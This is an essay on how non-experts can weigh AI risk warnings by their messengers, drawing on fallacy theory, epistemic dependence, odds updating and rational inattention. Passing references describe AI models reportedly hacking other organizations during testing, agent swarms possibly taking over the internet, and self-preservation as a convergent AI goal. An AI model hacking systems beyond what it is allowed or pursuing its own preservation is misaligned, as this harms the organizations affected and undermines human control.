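# Judging AI risk claims by who makes them: when non-experts can rely on the messenger

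## What it means to judge a warning by its messenger

Judging a claim by its messenger means using facts about the speaker, such as training, employer, record and financial interest, to decide whether to look into the claim and how far to believe it in the meantime. People do this every day with doctors, mechanics and weather forecasters, and they also do it with AI risk claims (claims that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or the lasting loss of human control). The messenger may be a person or an organization, and may warn or reassure. Most people who hear such claims have little time and no technical training, so the speaker's identity may be the only thing they feel able to assess.

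In September 2026 people argued publicly about this habit. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote the same weekend that development should go more slowly than it otherwise could. Alex Veiga reported both remarks in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) and wrote that "no one knows" how reasonable such fears are.

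Other writers asked what the companies stood to gain. Experts and analysts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* pointed to planned stock-market listings and the coming midterm elections. Three articles treated the warnings as salesmanship: Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), and Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Scott Alexander replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that AI experts with no tie to the big companies worry just as much. The charge and the reply are both about the people giving the warnings, and neither addresses whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

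Suppose a city council member has read the headlines and must comment on them by tomorrow. Her aide has two hours to prepare a briefing. The aide can read, count and make phone calls, but she cannot evaluate an AI system or reach anyone tonight who will do it for her. What can the aide reasonably conclude from who is making the claims?

### Three uses of the messenger

Whether a non-expert can rely on the messenger depends on what she wants to decide. She may want to know whether to read on, how far to believe a claim made without an argument, or whether an argument is sound.

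A non-expert can use facts about the writers to decide how to spend her reading time. If a search turns up forty articles and she can read four, the writers' names and affiliations are a quick clue to which four are worth reading. A poor choice wastes half an hour but doesn't commit her to any view about AI. Facts about the speaker can also be a reason to read more closely. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, David Hitchcock describes a 2005 talk on climate change in which the presenter showed a slide stating that people with much to lose from new policies backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to the presenter that such a remark works as a warning to scrutinize the critics' arguments carefully, and the presenter agreed that this was exactly his point.

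When someone makes a bare assertion, a statement with no reasons attached, the speaker is nearly all the listener has to go on. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. A listener who understands it but has never considered it has far better grounds to accept it from a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old. Goldman also describes a driver resting with his eyes shut who hears somebody nearby call out the make and color of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with numbers in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Arthur assigns a 90% probability to a counterintuitive statement about rocks from a famous geologist, but only 10% to an equally counterintuitive one from a teenage delinquent.

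Soundness, by contrast, does not depend on the messenger. An argument is sound if it is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and if the premises are true. Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that nothing else counts, including the class, race or political motives of the person who advances the argument. For example, someone might argue that companies have failed to contain the AI agents they test, that more capable agents will be harder to contain, and that without better safeguards there will therefore be worse escapes. This argument has the same strengths and gaps whether a chief executive, a rival or a schoolchild recites it. The aide may have trouble judging it, but learning who wrote it will not change whether it is sound.

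### The genetic fallacy and the ad hominem

Logic textbooks have names for the mistake of judging whether a claim is true or an argument is sound by who makes it. One is the genetic fallacy, which Frank Scalambrino defines in *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) as concluding that a claim is true or false solely from its origin. Klement's example is a politician who takes a position on gun control because she learns from a study that she will lose the election otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong. If she had lost campaign money by taking it, observers might admire her courage, but that would not make the position right. People who discount AI executives because they profit, and people who believe a former employee because he gave up a fortune, can make the same error in opposite directions.

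An argument ad hominem ("to the person") uses something negative about a speaker or the speaker's situation against the speaker's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists three versions. The abusive version rejects a view because of a bad trait, as when someone calls Thompson's plan for the wetlands worthless because she hunted without a license. In the circumstantial version, the critic alleges that self-interest rather than evidence supports the view, as when people dismiss a factory owner's pollution study because it suits him, although the study may be good. The tu quoque ("you too") rejects advice because the adviser does not follow it. Critics use the circumstantial version when they charge that AI companies are selling something, and the tu quoque when they say the companies' leaders would stop building if they believed their own warnings.

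The labels overlap. When a president dismisses a senator's argument as "politically motivated", the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Genetic Fallacy* allows either label for the error, or a third, avoiding the issue.

Hitchcock goes further and denies that there is any ad hominem fallacy. He adopts the standard definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that is common and often deceptive. In the published examples he examines, he finds people questioning an opponent's credentials or putting readers on guard, which is legitimate, and people merely insulting an opponent, which is not reasoning. He finds no one claiming to have disproved anything. He may overestimate hurried readers. The introduction to Jacobin's essay moves straight from the charge that insiders want investment to the phrase "extinction fantasy", and a reader with two hours could easily take the charge as proof that the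 extinction risk is a fantasy. Hitchcock does agree that it would be a mistake to use an allegation of bias as proof that a position is incorrect, which is the point that matters to the aide.

### Where the line blurs

Most arguments the aide meets about AI contain premises that she can only take on somebody's word. An argument for slower development may start, for example, from Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing. She can work out for herself whether the conclusion follows from that premise, but unless the organizations concerned confirm it, she has only the company's word that it is true. The company's honesty therefore affects how far she should believe the premise and, through it, the conclusion. Each further premise she takes on trust adds doubt. If an argument needs three unrelated premises and she gives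 each an 80% chance of being true on the speaker's word, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

Some arguments about AI risk use the messengers' beliefs as evidence. One might reason that the heads of the leading AI companies are worried, that the best explanation is that they have seen something worrying, and that there is therefore something to worry about. Klement thinks it respectable to argue this way, from the fact that somebody holds a belief to the belief's truth. But a critic may answer such an argument by offering a better explanation of the belief. "They are worried because worry sells" is a fair answer, and Alexander's point about unaffiliated experts is a fair reply, since the commercial explanation does not cover people with nothing to sell. The September quarrel was therefore a dispute over what the executives' worry is evidence of, rather than a mere exchange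 of fallacies. If the critics are right, the argument from the executives' worry fails, but every other argument about AI risk is unaffected.

Klement also explains why the origin of a belief seldom shows that the belief is false. If a speaker forms beliefs by a reliable method, listeners have a reason to think those beliefs are true. But an unreliable method, such as wishful thinking or consulting a magic eight-ball, does not give them a reason to think the beliefs are false, since even the eight-ball gets half of its yes-or-no questions right. Only an "anti-reliable" method, one that is wrong more often than right, would give them that reason, and such methods are rare.

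### Relying on reasons one cannot check

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is often rational to believe something without being able to examine the evidence for it. Suppose that person A has evidence for a proposition and person B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for instance because B knows that A has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that B's belief in the proposition is then rational, even if B, like the aide, has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it.

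Hardwig argues mainly that it would be absurd to call secondhand belief irrational. People in any complex culture know far more between them than one person could learn, so if secondhand belief were irrational, the growth of knowledge would make everybody less rational. Experts rely on secondhand belief too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years on collecting the data alone. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself."

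Judging a warning by its messenger deliberately breaks Immanuel Kant's rule to "think for oneself", which he saw as a way to avoid error. Today people are more often told to judge arguments on their merits. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) do this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They restate three popular objections to worrying about AI catastrophe as premises and conclusions, and they say that who makes the objections is of little or no relevance. One objection is that talk of extinction attracts investment, among other effects, and so distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues confirm that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and they suggest that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. A non-expert could not have learned this by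 studying the critics' motives. However, judging arguments on their merits takes a lot of work, and seven authors needed a full paper to cover three of them.

Willard (1990), in *Authority*, sees a dilemma for public decision-makers, who cannot avoid depending on experts even though deference tends to close off debate. Willard does not think that demanding individuals master complex fields would solve this. Hardwig writes more bluntly that a patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up a little. This advice is uncomfortable for someone who has two hours and planned to spend them reading up a little.

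Still, Hardwig's case for relying on experts covers only part of the AI dispute, because it assumes that sustained inquiry helps to settle the question. That is plausible for the lifespan of a particle and much less so for what AI will do to humanity. Hardwig grants that when experts disagree and nobody can rank them, a layperson must suspend belief or settle the matter on some nonrational basis. Goldman objects that such "blind" reliance seems to leave the layperson without justification. He asks what evidence a novice can gather for choosing between rival experts, which he calls the novice/expert problem.

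Hardwig also allows that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He observes that such doubts matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the arguments and will detect a colleague's bias. The aide therefore has to consider who pays the speaker, even though a computer scientist could ignore it.

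### Updating by odds

She still needs a way to give some weight to who is speaking without letting that alone decide her view, and probability theory provides one. A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%, and a prior is their credence before seeing a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

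The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose it rains on 10% of afternoons in a town, so the prior odds of rain are 1 to 9. A shopkeeper forecasts rain on 80% of the afternoons when it rains and 20% of those when it doesn't, so his forecast has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 9 that it will rain when he forecasts it, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%. Counting days gives the same result. In 100 afternoons, he correctly forecasts rain on 8 of the 10 rainy ones and wrongly forecasts it on 18 of the 90 dry ones, so he is right on 8 of the 26 afternoons when he forecasts rain.

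This result surprises many people, who expect to be fairly sure of rain after hearing a forecaster with an 80% hit rate predict it. The forecast triples the credence in rain, but rain is still less likely than not because it was unlikely to begin with.

Reassurance works the same way, with a ratio below 1. If the shopkeeper's neighbor is four times as likely to promise a dry afternoon when it will be dry as when it will rain, the ratio for rain is one quarter. Her promise lowers the odds of rain from 1:9 to 1:36, a probability a little under 3%.

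Arthur's two judgments about rocks also fit the scheme. Suppose he would have given either statement a 10% probability before anyone spoke. The delinquent's word then has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, while the geologist's word has a ratio of 81 because it moves the odds from 1:9 to 9:1.

(Hardwig would object to the bookkeeping, since he denies that an expert's say-so is evidence for the claim itself. He adds that most of his argument survives if one merely grants that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.)

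A ratio of 1 is also right for a speaker who would say the same thing whether or not it was true. If the aide decides that an executive would issue his warning either way, she should return to the credence she had before he spoke. She should go below it only if she has grounds to think he is more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true, and a motive to sell is not enough by itself to show that.

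## Deciding how much attention a claim deserves

Once the aide has a rough credence in a claim based on who is making it, she has to decide whether to read the argument for it. Sorting claims this way is messenger-based triage. Economists have worked out when a busy person does best by leaving available information unread, so skipping an argument because of its author can be sensible even if it looks lazy or closed-minded. The same reasoning helps the aide choose what to read first.

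### The price of attention

The economist Christopher Sims set out the theory of rational inattention in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). It describes people who could look up almost anything but cannot take it all in, so they choose what to attend to by weighing its benefit against its cost. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review the theory and present it as a choice in two steps. A person does not know some fact about the world, x, and has to choose an action, y. She first decides what to find out about x, and how precisely, and then acts on what she learns. In both steps, she tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

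E[U(y, x)] − λ × I(y; x)

The first term is her expected utility, which is how well her actions turn out on average given the facts. I(y; x), the mutual information between her action and the facts, measures how much she expects her uncertainty about x to shrink. λ (lambda) is the time or effort each unit of that reduction takes, so it is high for someone tired or rushed. Sims originally assumed instead that people have a fixed capacity for information. In that version, λ is the value of whatever else they could have attended to, which suits someone who has only two hours.

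Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrate the theory with an employer who must hire or reject a job applicant of unknown quality x. Rejecting the applicant is worth a known amount, R. Since the employer has only two options, all she needs to find out is whether x is above R, and any effort spent on learning how far above would be wasted. Her best policy gives each applicant this chance of being hired:

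P(hire, given x) = e^((x + b)/λ) ÷ [e^((x + b)/λ) + e^(R/λ)]

If b is zero, this is the standard "logit" curve, which rises from almost 0 for terrible applicants to almost 1 for outstanding ones. The employer rarely hires a terrible applicant or rejects an outstanding one, and she makes most of her mistakes on borderline applicants, where mistakes do the least harm. If attention takes more effort, the curve flattens and she makes more mistakes of every kind.

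The term b is a bias that comes from what she believed before she opened the file. It equals λ times the logarithm of her overall odds of hiring such an applicant. If applicants from a certain school are usually good, b is positive for them, and she treats each one as better than he is by b. Relying on this bias is the best use of her limited attention if her beliefs about the school are right.

An employer whose prior is strong enough should not read the applicant's file at all. In one of the review's illustrations, the applicant's quality is either half a unit above R or half a unit below it. The employer hires or rejects on her prior alone once the expected quality is about 0.4 units from R in either direction, which means she is about 90% sure which side of R the applicant is on.

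Someone who encounters an AI risk claim is in much the same position as an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. She can act on the claim or not, and she learns something from the messenger's name before she reads further, as the employer does from the name of the applicant's school.

### When reading can change the decision

Suppose the claim is that AI agents may soon attack city computer systems, and the council could pay for a manual backup for its water supply. Paying for the backup scores 100 points if the claim is true and −10 if it is false, while doing nothing scores zero. If the aide gives the claim a probability of p, the backup's average score is 100p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. The threshold is low because the backup costs little compared with the harm it would prevent.

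Suppose also that when the aide reads the argument carefully, she reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A verdict of "true" then multiplies her odds by 4, and a verdict of "false" divides them by 4. Since her threshold is odds of 1 to 10, reading can change her decision only if she starts between 1 to 40 and 4 to 10, a credence between about 2.4% and 28.6%. Below that range, even a verdict of "true" would leave her under the threshold, and above it, even a verdict of "false" would leave her over the threshold.

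Outside this band, she would make the same decision whatever she concluded from reading the argument. Reading it may still interest her, but it cannot help her decide, even if it takes no time.

Suppose a non-expert would think a claim has a 1% chance of being true if she didn't know who made it. Learning who made it can raise or lower her estimate, moving it into or out of the range where the claim deserves her attention.

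| Likelihood ratio of the messenger's word | Her credence after hearing who said it | Her best course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (would say it either way) | 1% | Ignore the claim |
| 4 | 3.9% | Read the argument |
| 10 | 9.2% | Read the argument |
| 81 (Arthur's geologist) | 45% | Act without reading |

So she has the same reason to skip a speaker's argument whether she trusts the speaker completely or learns nothing from the speaker's word. Reassurances can also move her out of the band. If she starts at 20% and hears a denial with a likelihood ratio of 1/20, her credence falls to about 1.2%, and she can drop the subject without reading either side's case.

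The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of deciding now. If the aide reads first and acts only on a favorable verdict, she gains 100 points in 80% of the cases where the claim is true and loses 10 in 20% of the cases where it is false, for an average of 82p − 2. Below the threshold, she would have done nothing without reading, so that average is the whole value of reading. Above it, she would have acted anyway, so the value of reading is that average minus the average from acting without reading, or 8 − 28p. The value of reading is highest at the threshold, at about 5.5 points.

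If the time she spends reading is worth 2 points to her, the band narrows to between 4.9% and 21.4%. If it is worth more than about 5.5 points, the band disappears and she should decide based on the messenger alone.

These figures suggest that when the aide chooses four articles out of forty, and the articles concern different claims with similar stakes, she should start with the claims on which she is closest to changing her recommendation, rather than those she finds most believable. Reading about a claim at 9% credence is more than twice as valuable as reading about one at 20% (5.4 points against 2.4), and more than ten times as valuable as reading about one at 3%.

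The example is simpler than Sims's theory because it offers her a single test of fixed accuracy, whereas a rationally inattentive person can choose which questions to ask and how hard to pursue them. The full theory still gives a range of credences in which she should look into the claim. She should ignore the claim without looking into it when p × e^(100/λ) + (1 − p) × e^(−10/λ) is no more than 1, and a similar condition determines when she should act without looking. If λ is 40 points per unit of information (in natural-logarithm units), the range is about 1.9% to 23.6%. If λ is 100, it shrinks to about 5.2% to 14.3%.

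The band also depends on how bad the claimed disaster is. If acting on a true claim gained 10,000 points instead of 100, the band would run from about 0.025% to 0.4%, and the aide should act without reading if his credence is above 0.4%. This is why an unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention when an equally unlikely nuisance does not. But the size of the disaster is often part of the messenger's claim, and he can easily exaggerate it, so the aide should be as cautious about the messenger's estimate of the size as about his estimate of the odds.

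### Voters, aides and the size of the stakes

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters have good reason to stay uninformed. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who studies the issues puts in all the effort and gets almost none of the benefit. This is known as rational ignorance.

Suppose a resident will vote in a referendum on the water backup, and her vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding it. All of her stakes shrink by that factor, so the most she can expect to gain by reading falls from 5.5 points to about 0.00005. The limits of 2.4% and 28.6% stay the same, because they depend on the ratio of gains to losses and on her accuracy as a reader. But even between those limits, reading is not worth half an hour, because almost any other use of that time is better.

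Downs's conclusion depends on whose benefit the voter counts. If a million residents each stand to gain or lose as much as she does, and she cares about them all equally, the value of reading rises to about 55 points. A public-spirited voter may therefore have good reason to read even when her own stake is too small to justify it.

The aide's stakes are higher because her employer may act on what she writes. If they are ten times those in the original example and reading still subtracts 2 points, she should read at credences from 2.7% to 27.9%, which is almost the whole band. Raising the stakes further would widen that range very little. For reading to be worthwhile outside the band, she needs a better way of judging arguments or a claim with a different balance of gains and losses.

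Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a model by Matějka and Tabellini in which voters follow the issues that matter most to them and ignore others. Politicians respond by courting small groups with strong feelings, and they underfund public goods that help everyone a little. Protection against an AI catastrophe would help everyone, but few voters would notice on any given day whether they had it. If voters and politicians behave as they do in the model, such protection will get too little money even if the warnings are true.

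Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when the stakes are higher. The review describes professional forecasters in Brazil who could update their inflation forecasts whenever they liked but were entered in a monthly contest. On contest days, far more of them updated their forecasts, and their accuracy rose sharply.

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested how people use the messenger when they have little at stake. Students heard a recorded case for making seniors pass a comprehensive exam in their major. Some learned that the university might introduce the exam the next year, when they would have to take it, and others that it would come in ten years, after they had left. The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments and the source, either the Carnegie Commission on Higher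 Education or a high school class. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would not responded mainly to the expertise of the source.

This is roughly what rational inattention predicts. But the researchers had chosen strong and weak arguments that students could tell apart if they tried, so the experiment does not show that a motivated reader can judge a hard technical argument. An aide who cares a great deal about AI may still be unable to tell a good case from a bad one.

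### Unread résumés

If a name changes what people expect of an applicant, it should also change how much they read about that applicant. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) tested this by tracking whether employers and landlords opened the information that applicants had sent them. They predicted that a negative stereotype would reduce attention in "cherry-picking" markets, where most applicants fail and decision-makers read to find the exceptional ones, and increase it in "lemon-dropping" markets, where most applicants succeed and decision-makers read to catch the bad ones.

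The detailed figures come from an earlier discussion paper by Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014). In the Czech Republic, the researchers answered apartment advertisements as fictitious tenants. When the email contained no personal details, landlords offered a viewing to 78% of applicants with a majority-sounding Czech name but only 41% of those with an Asian- or Roma-sounding name. When the email linked to a personal website, landlords opened it for 41% of the minority applicants and 33% of the majority ones. They also uncovered more facts about minority applicants, an average of 1.75 out of five, compared with 1.29 for majority applicants.

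The result was reversed for job applications, at least for one of the minorities. The researchers answered 274 Czech job openings, and employers invited only about 9% of the applicants to an interview. Employers opened 63% of the résumés sent under the majority name and 47% of those sent under the Asian name. They opened 66% of those sent under the Roma name, even though they invited fewer Roma than majority applicants, so the model fits this group less well.

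In Germany, a Turkish name reduced the share of employers who tried to open the résumé from 81% to 75%. The résumé link led to an error message, and 19% of employers wrote back to ask applicants with a Turkish name for another copy, compared with 31% for applicants with a German-sounding name. Mentioning 18 months of unemployment also reduced attention, which suggests that employers respond to other signs of low quality as well as to ethnicity.

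Landlords read more about minority applicants and used what they read, which suggests that curiosity was not their only reason. Minority applicants who added a sentence about their steady job and college degree were invited 15 percentage points more often, while the same sentence had no effect for majority applicants. Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tenants differs from choosing employees in many ways, and they could not test the reversal within a single market. The experiments therefore do not prove their explanation, though it is the simplest one available.

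A low opinion of a source can count twice when a reader sorts warnings, because it lowers her starting credence and makes her less likely to see the evidence that would raise it. In a 2013 version of their paper, Bartoš and colleagues found that an Asian name's disadvantage in getting an interview fell from 8.1 to 6.6 percentage points once they allowed for whether the employer had opened the résumé. That reduction of about a fifth was not statistically significant, and opening a résumé link is a crude measure of attention, so the figure is only suggestive.

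An aide who ignores most warnings will skip those from unfamiliar or disreputable authors, and will miss any good arguments they make. If she accepts most reassurances, she will look hardest at those from people she distrusts and accept a respected scientist's denial without reading it. Distrust of a speaker therefore leads her to read less closely when she dismisses claims by default, and more closely when she accepts them by default.

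The point at which the aide learns an author's name also matters. In the model, a disadvantaged group usually does better if the decision-maker learns that an applicant belongs to it only after choosing how closely to read. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that name-blind applications, or quotas in the early stages of selection, could reduce the harm. The aide could apply these ideas by asking a colleague to remove the bylines from a few summaries, or by keeping one of her four places for an author she would normally skip. Either would take up some of the time she saves by relying on names.

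### Readers who are too easy to persuade

Reading takes time, but Scott Alexander suggests a more worrying problem in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*: it can leave a novice more confident and no better informed. He found Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history convincing, then found a rebuttal just as convincing, and had the same experience with the replies that followed. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field and should accept the view of mainstream scholars. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, he reasons, then being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep the credence he started with.

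In the example, Alexander's accuracy as a reader of ancient history is 50%. Both verdicts then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the band closes completely. Giving him more time or raising the stakes would not help. The practical danger is that he will feel convinced anyway and act on that feeling, which carries no information. A novice who knows this about herself has a reason to rely on the messenger even if she has plenty of time to examine the argument.

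One reply is that few readers are this helpless about everything. If the aide is right 60% of the time, and reading takes no time or effort, she should still read when her credence is between about 6.3% and 13%. She may also be able to check part of an argument she cannot judge as a whole, for instance by noticing that its conclusion does not follow from its premises.

A gullible reader can also learn from arguments that fail to persuade her. Suppose the case for a claim convinces the aide 80% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Being convinced has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, so it should barely raise her confidence in the claim. Remaining unconvinced has a ratio of one half, so it should lower her confidence by more.

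Alexander's policy also works only when there is an authority to defer to. He could defer to the scholars because they largely agreed about Velikovsky. Prominent experts on AI catastrophe are divided, so a novice who tries to follow his policy there still faces Goldman's problem of choosing between them.

### Where the defense is weakest

The case for using the messenger to decide which claims deserve attention is strongest when people make such decisions repeatedly. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect their theory to work best for repeated decisions, because people have had time to learn what is worth noticing. A personnel manager who sees hundreds of résumés a day knows which lines matter, and a driver knows where to look for road signs. But if the car ahead bursts a tire and spins, the same driver is unlikely to pick out exactly the information she needs. The aide's first briefing on AI catastrophe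 is more like the burst tire, because she has had no feedback on her work on the subject and has no tested routine to follow.

The theory can accommodate a mistaken prior, but according to the review, the mistake then does extra harm by misdirecting attention. Suppose the evidence about a messenger justifies a credence of 10%, but the aide dislikes his manner and settles on 1%. If there were nothing to read, she would lose 1 point on average by failing to act when she should. If there is an argument that takes no effort to read, someone with the right prior would read it and expect to gain 6.2 points. The aide leaves it unopened and gains nothing, so the same misjudgment now loses her more than six times as many points. She is also unlikely to discover her mistake, because she skipped the argument that might have corrected it.

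People's attention does not always follow costs and benefits, either. The review cites studies in which investors checked their accounts less often after the market fell, and people logged in more often when they expected a higher balance. Economists call this the ostrich effect. A council member may avoid an article about human extinction only because it is unpleasant, but tell herself she is skipping it because the author lacks credentials.

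This also limits what one can learn from experiments that give people information. An article listed by the European Central Bank argues that people may respond strongly to information in an experiment but only weakly to similar communication in real life. Studies of how people react to AI risk arguments therefore don't show how many would have chosen to read them.

Even people with accurate priors prepare badly for unlikely events when their attention is limited. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018), in *Lack of preparation for rare events*, model people who can think through only a limited number of possible situations in advance. Planning for an event with a 1% chance of happening is wasted 99% of the time, so they stop planning for it even though they would still lose a lot if it happened. In equilibrium, the loss from acting badly in a situation, multiplied by that situation's probability,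 is the same for every situation.

Suppose each year has a 99% chance of being normal and a 1% chance of bringing a disaster. If the loss from poor preparation is 1 point in a normal year, the rule implies a loss of 99 points in a disaster, because 0.99 × 1 equals 0.01 × 99. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the loss is 999 times as large as in a normal year. People in the model prepare so little because they have limited attention and most years are normal, not because they reason badly.

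An earlier version, *Inattention to rare events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2015), names the global financial crisis, the European debt crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident as disasters that became worse because key decision-makers were unprepared. A still earlier version with the same title gives three conditions under which people stay unprepared: the event is improbable, the right response differs greatly from what they normally do, and preparing is more useful if others prepare too. Many officials would probably say that an AI catastrophe meets all three. A city gains little from planning alone for a loss of control over AI systems, and its ordinary emergency drills may not help.

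People prepare less well when they would not bear the full loss from their decisions. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011) find that people process less information under limited liability, particularly about very bad and very unlikely events. A company that would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe has less reason to investigate whether it could cause one, so executives who tell the aide they see no danger may be sincere but not have looked very hard.

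The effect also applies to the council member who employs the aide. Suppose the city would lose 100 points if a true warning were ignored, but she would personally lose at most 20, and she would still lose 10 from a needless precaution. Judged by her own losses, she should act only if her credence in the warning is above one third, and reading further is worthwhile only if her credence starts between 11.1% and 66.7%. A warning at 10% would justify the precaution for the city even if nobody read further, yet she has no selfish reason to open it. Even if the risk were extinction, her personal stake would be smaller than the public's, because everyone else would lose everything too.

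Governments sometimes require people to think about risks they would not choose to think about. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, requires each systemically important financial institution to write a "living will", a plan for closing in an orderly way if it fails. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that the underpreparation result can justify this rule. A council could do something similar on a small scale by asking its staff to read a few warnings every year that seem unlikely to be true, including some from people they would normally ignore.

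## Checking whether the speaker is placed to know

The earlier examples assumed how much a messenger's word counts as evidence, but the aide has to estimate that herself. Her estimate should depend above all on whether the speaker is in a position to know. The word of an honest speaker who has no way of knowing has a likelihood ratio of 1, like that of the blindfolded man who describes passing cars. The aide will find it harder to tell which AI experts know what they are talking about than to notice a blindfold.

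### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman compares a novice facing two rival experts to a juror facing two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for similar checks that a novice could run on experts without becoming one. He lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts offer for their own views and against each other's
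- agreement from other experts, which counts for less if they merely copy one another
- other experts' ratings of them, including degrees and professional credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

None of these helps much if the field has no real experts. Goldman requires an expert to know many truths about a field and to be able to answer new questions in it, so being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, counts Ptolemy as an expert astronomer in his time, even though he did not know that the earth goes around the sun. Grundmann says Franz Gall, who assessed people's personalities from the shape of their skulls, was never an expert, because nobody can do that competently. It is not yet clear whether people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have real expertise,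 as Ptolemy did, or are attempting something nobody can do competently, as Gall was.

Goldman also recognizes a weaker kind of expert, who knows the existing evidence and how leading researchers interpret it but may still draw the wrong conclusion. This is the kind of expert on AI catastrophe that the aide can realistically hope to find.

### Judging a debate

Goldman calls an expert's statement esoteric if a novice cannot check whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. A statement may be esoteric because the novice does not understand it. The aide, for example, may never have heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Other statements are esoteric even though she understands them, such as the claim that a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

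Experts' arguments usually contain many premises that a novice can't assess, so they seldom give her direct grounds for believing the conclusion. Goldman thinks a debate can still give her indirect grounds. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

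Even the stronger version of this test has critics. Grundmann gives debating ability no substantial weight, because a quack may raise and answer objections as readily as an expert, and only an expert can tell whether the answers are good. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. If a trained debater wins 80% of her debates whichever side she takes, her winning is no evidence that her side is right.

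### Anderson's criteria

Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high school education and web access can judge which scientists to trust. She tells readers to check a speaker's expertise, honesty and responsiveness to criticism, and then to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.

Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree or a distant applied profession, and then by scientists with doctorates in other fields. Next come outsiders with a relevant skill, such as a statistician who checks a field's statistics. Above them are people with doctorates in the field, active researchers, researchers whose findings others build on, and finally the field's leaders. She gives the top three levels much more weight than the rest.

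Conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and misrepresentation of opponents all count against a speaker's honesty. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review, going to the press before making a case to experts, and repeating a claim without responding to a public refutation. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from four-legged animals to whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can still see that the denier hasn't responded to the evidence.

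This test is easier for a novice to apply than Goldman's because it only exposes people who do not respond at all. It is also easier to pass. Anderson notes that if the denier had replied that two of the fossil animals were reptiles, the reply would have been false but still had the form of a rational answer.

The criteria work well for climate change, which is Anderson's example. Starting from a Google search and a Wikipedia article, she finds a review of scientific papers in which 75% accepted human-caused climate change, 25% took no position and none rejected it. The aide would find no such agreement about AI catastrophe. Amodei and Altman took their warnings straight to the public and their critics replied in magazines, so the rule against going to the press first counts against both sides.

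Anderson advises suspending judgment on questions without a consensus. The aide can withhold belief, but the council must still decide whether to pay for its manual water backup. In the earlier example, the backup was worth buying at any credence above about 9.1%. Someone who suspends judgment at a credence of 50% would therefore buy it, while someone who does so at 1% would not.

### Whose field is it?

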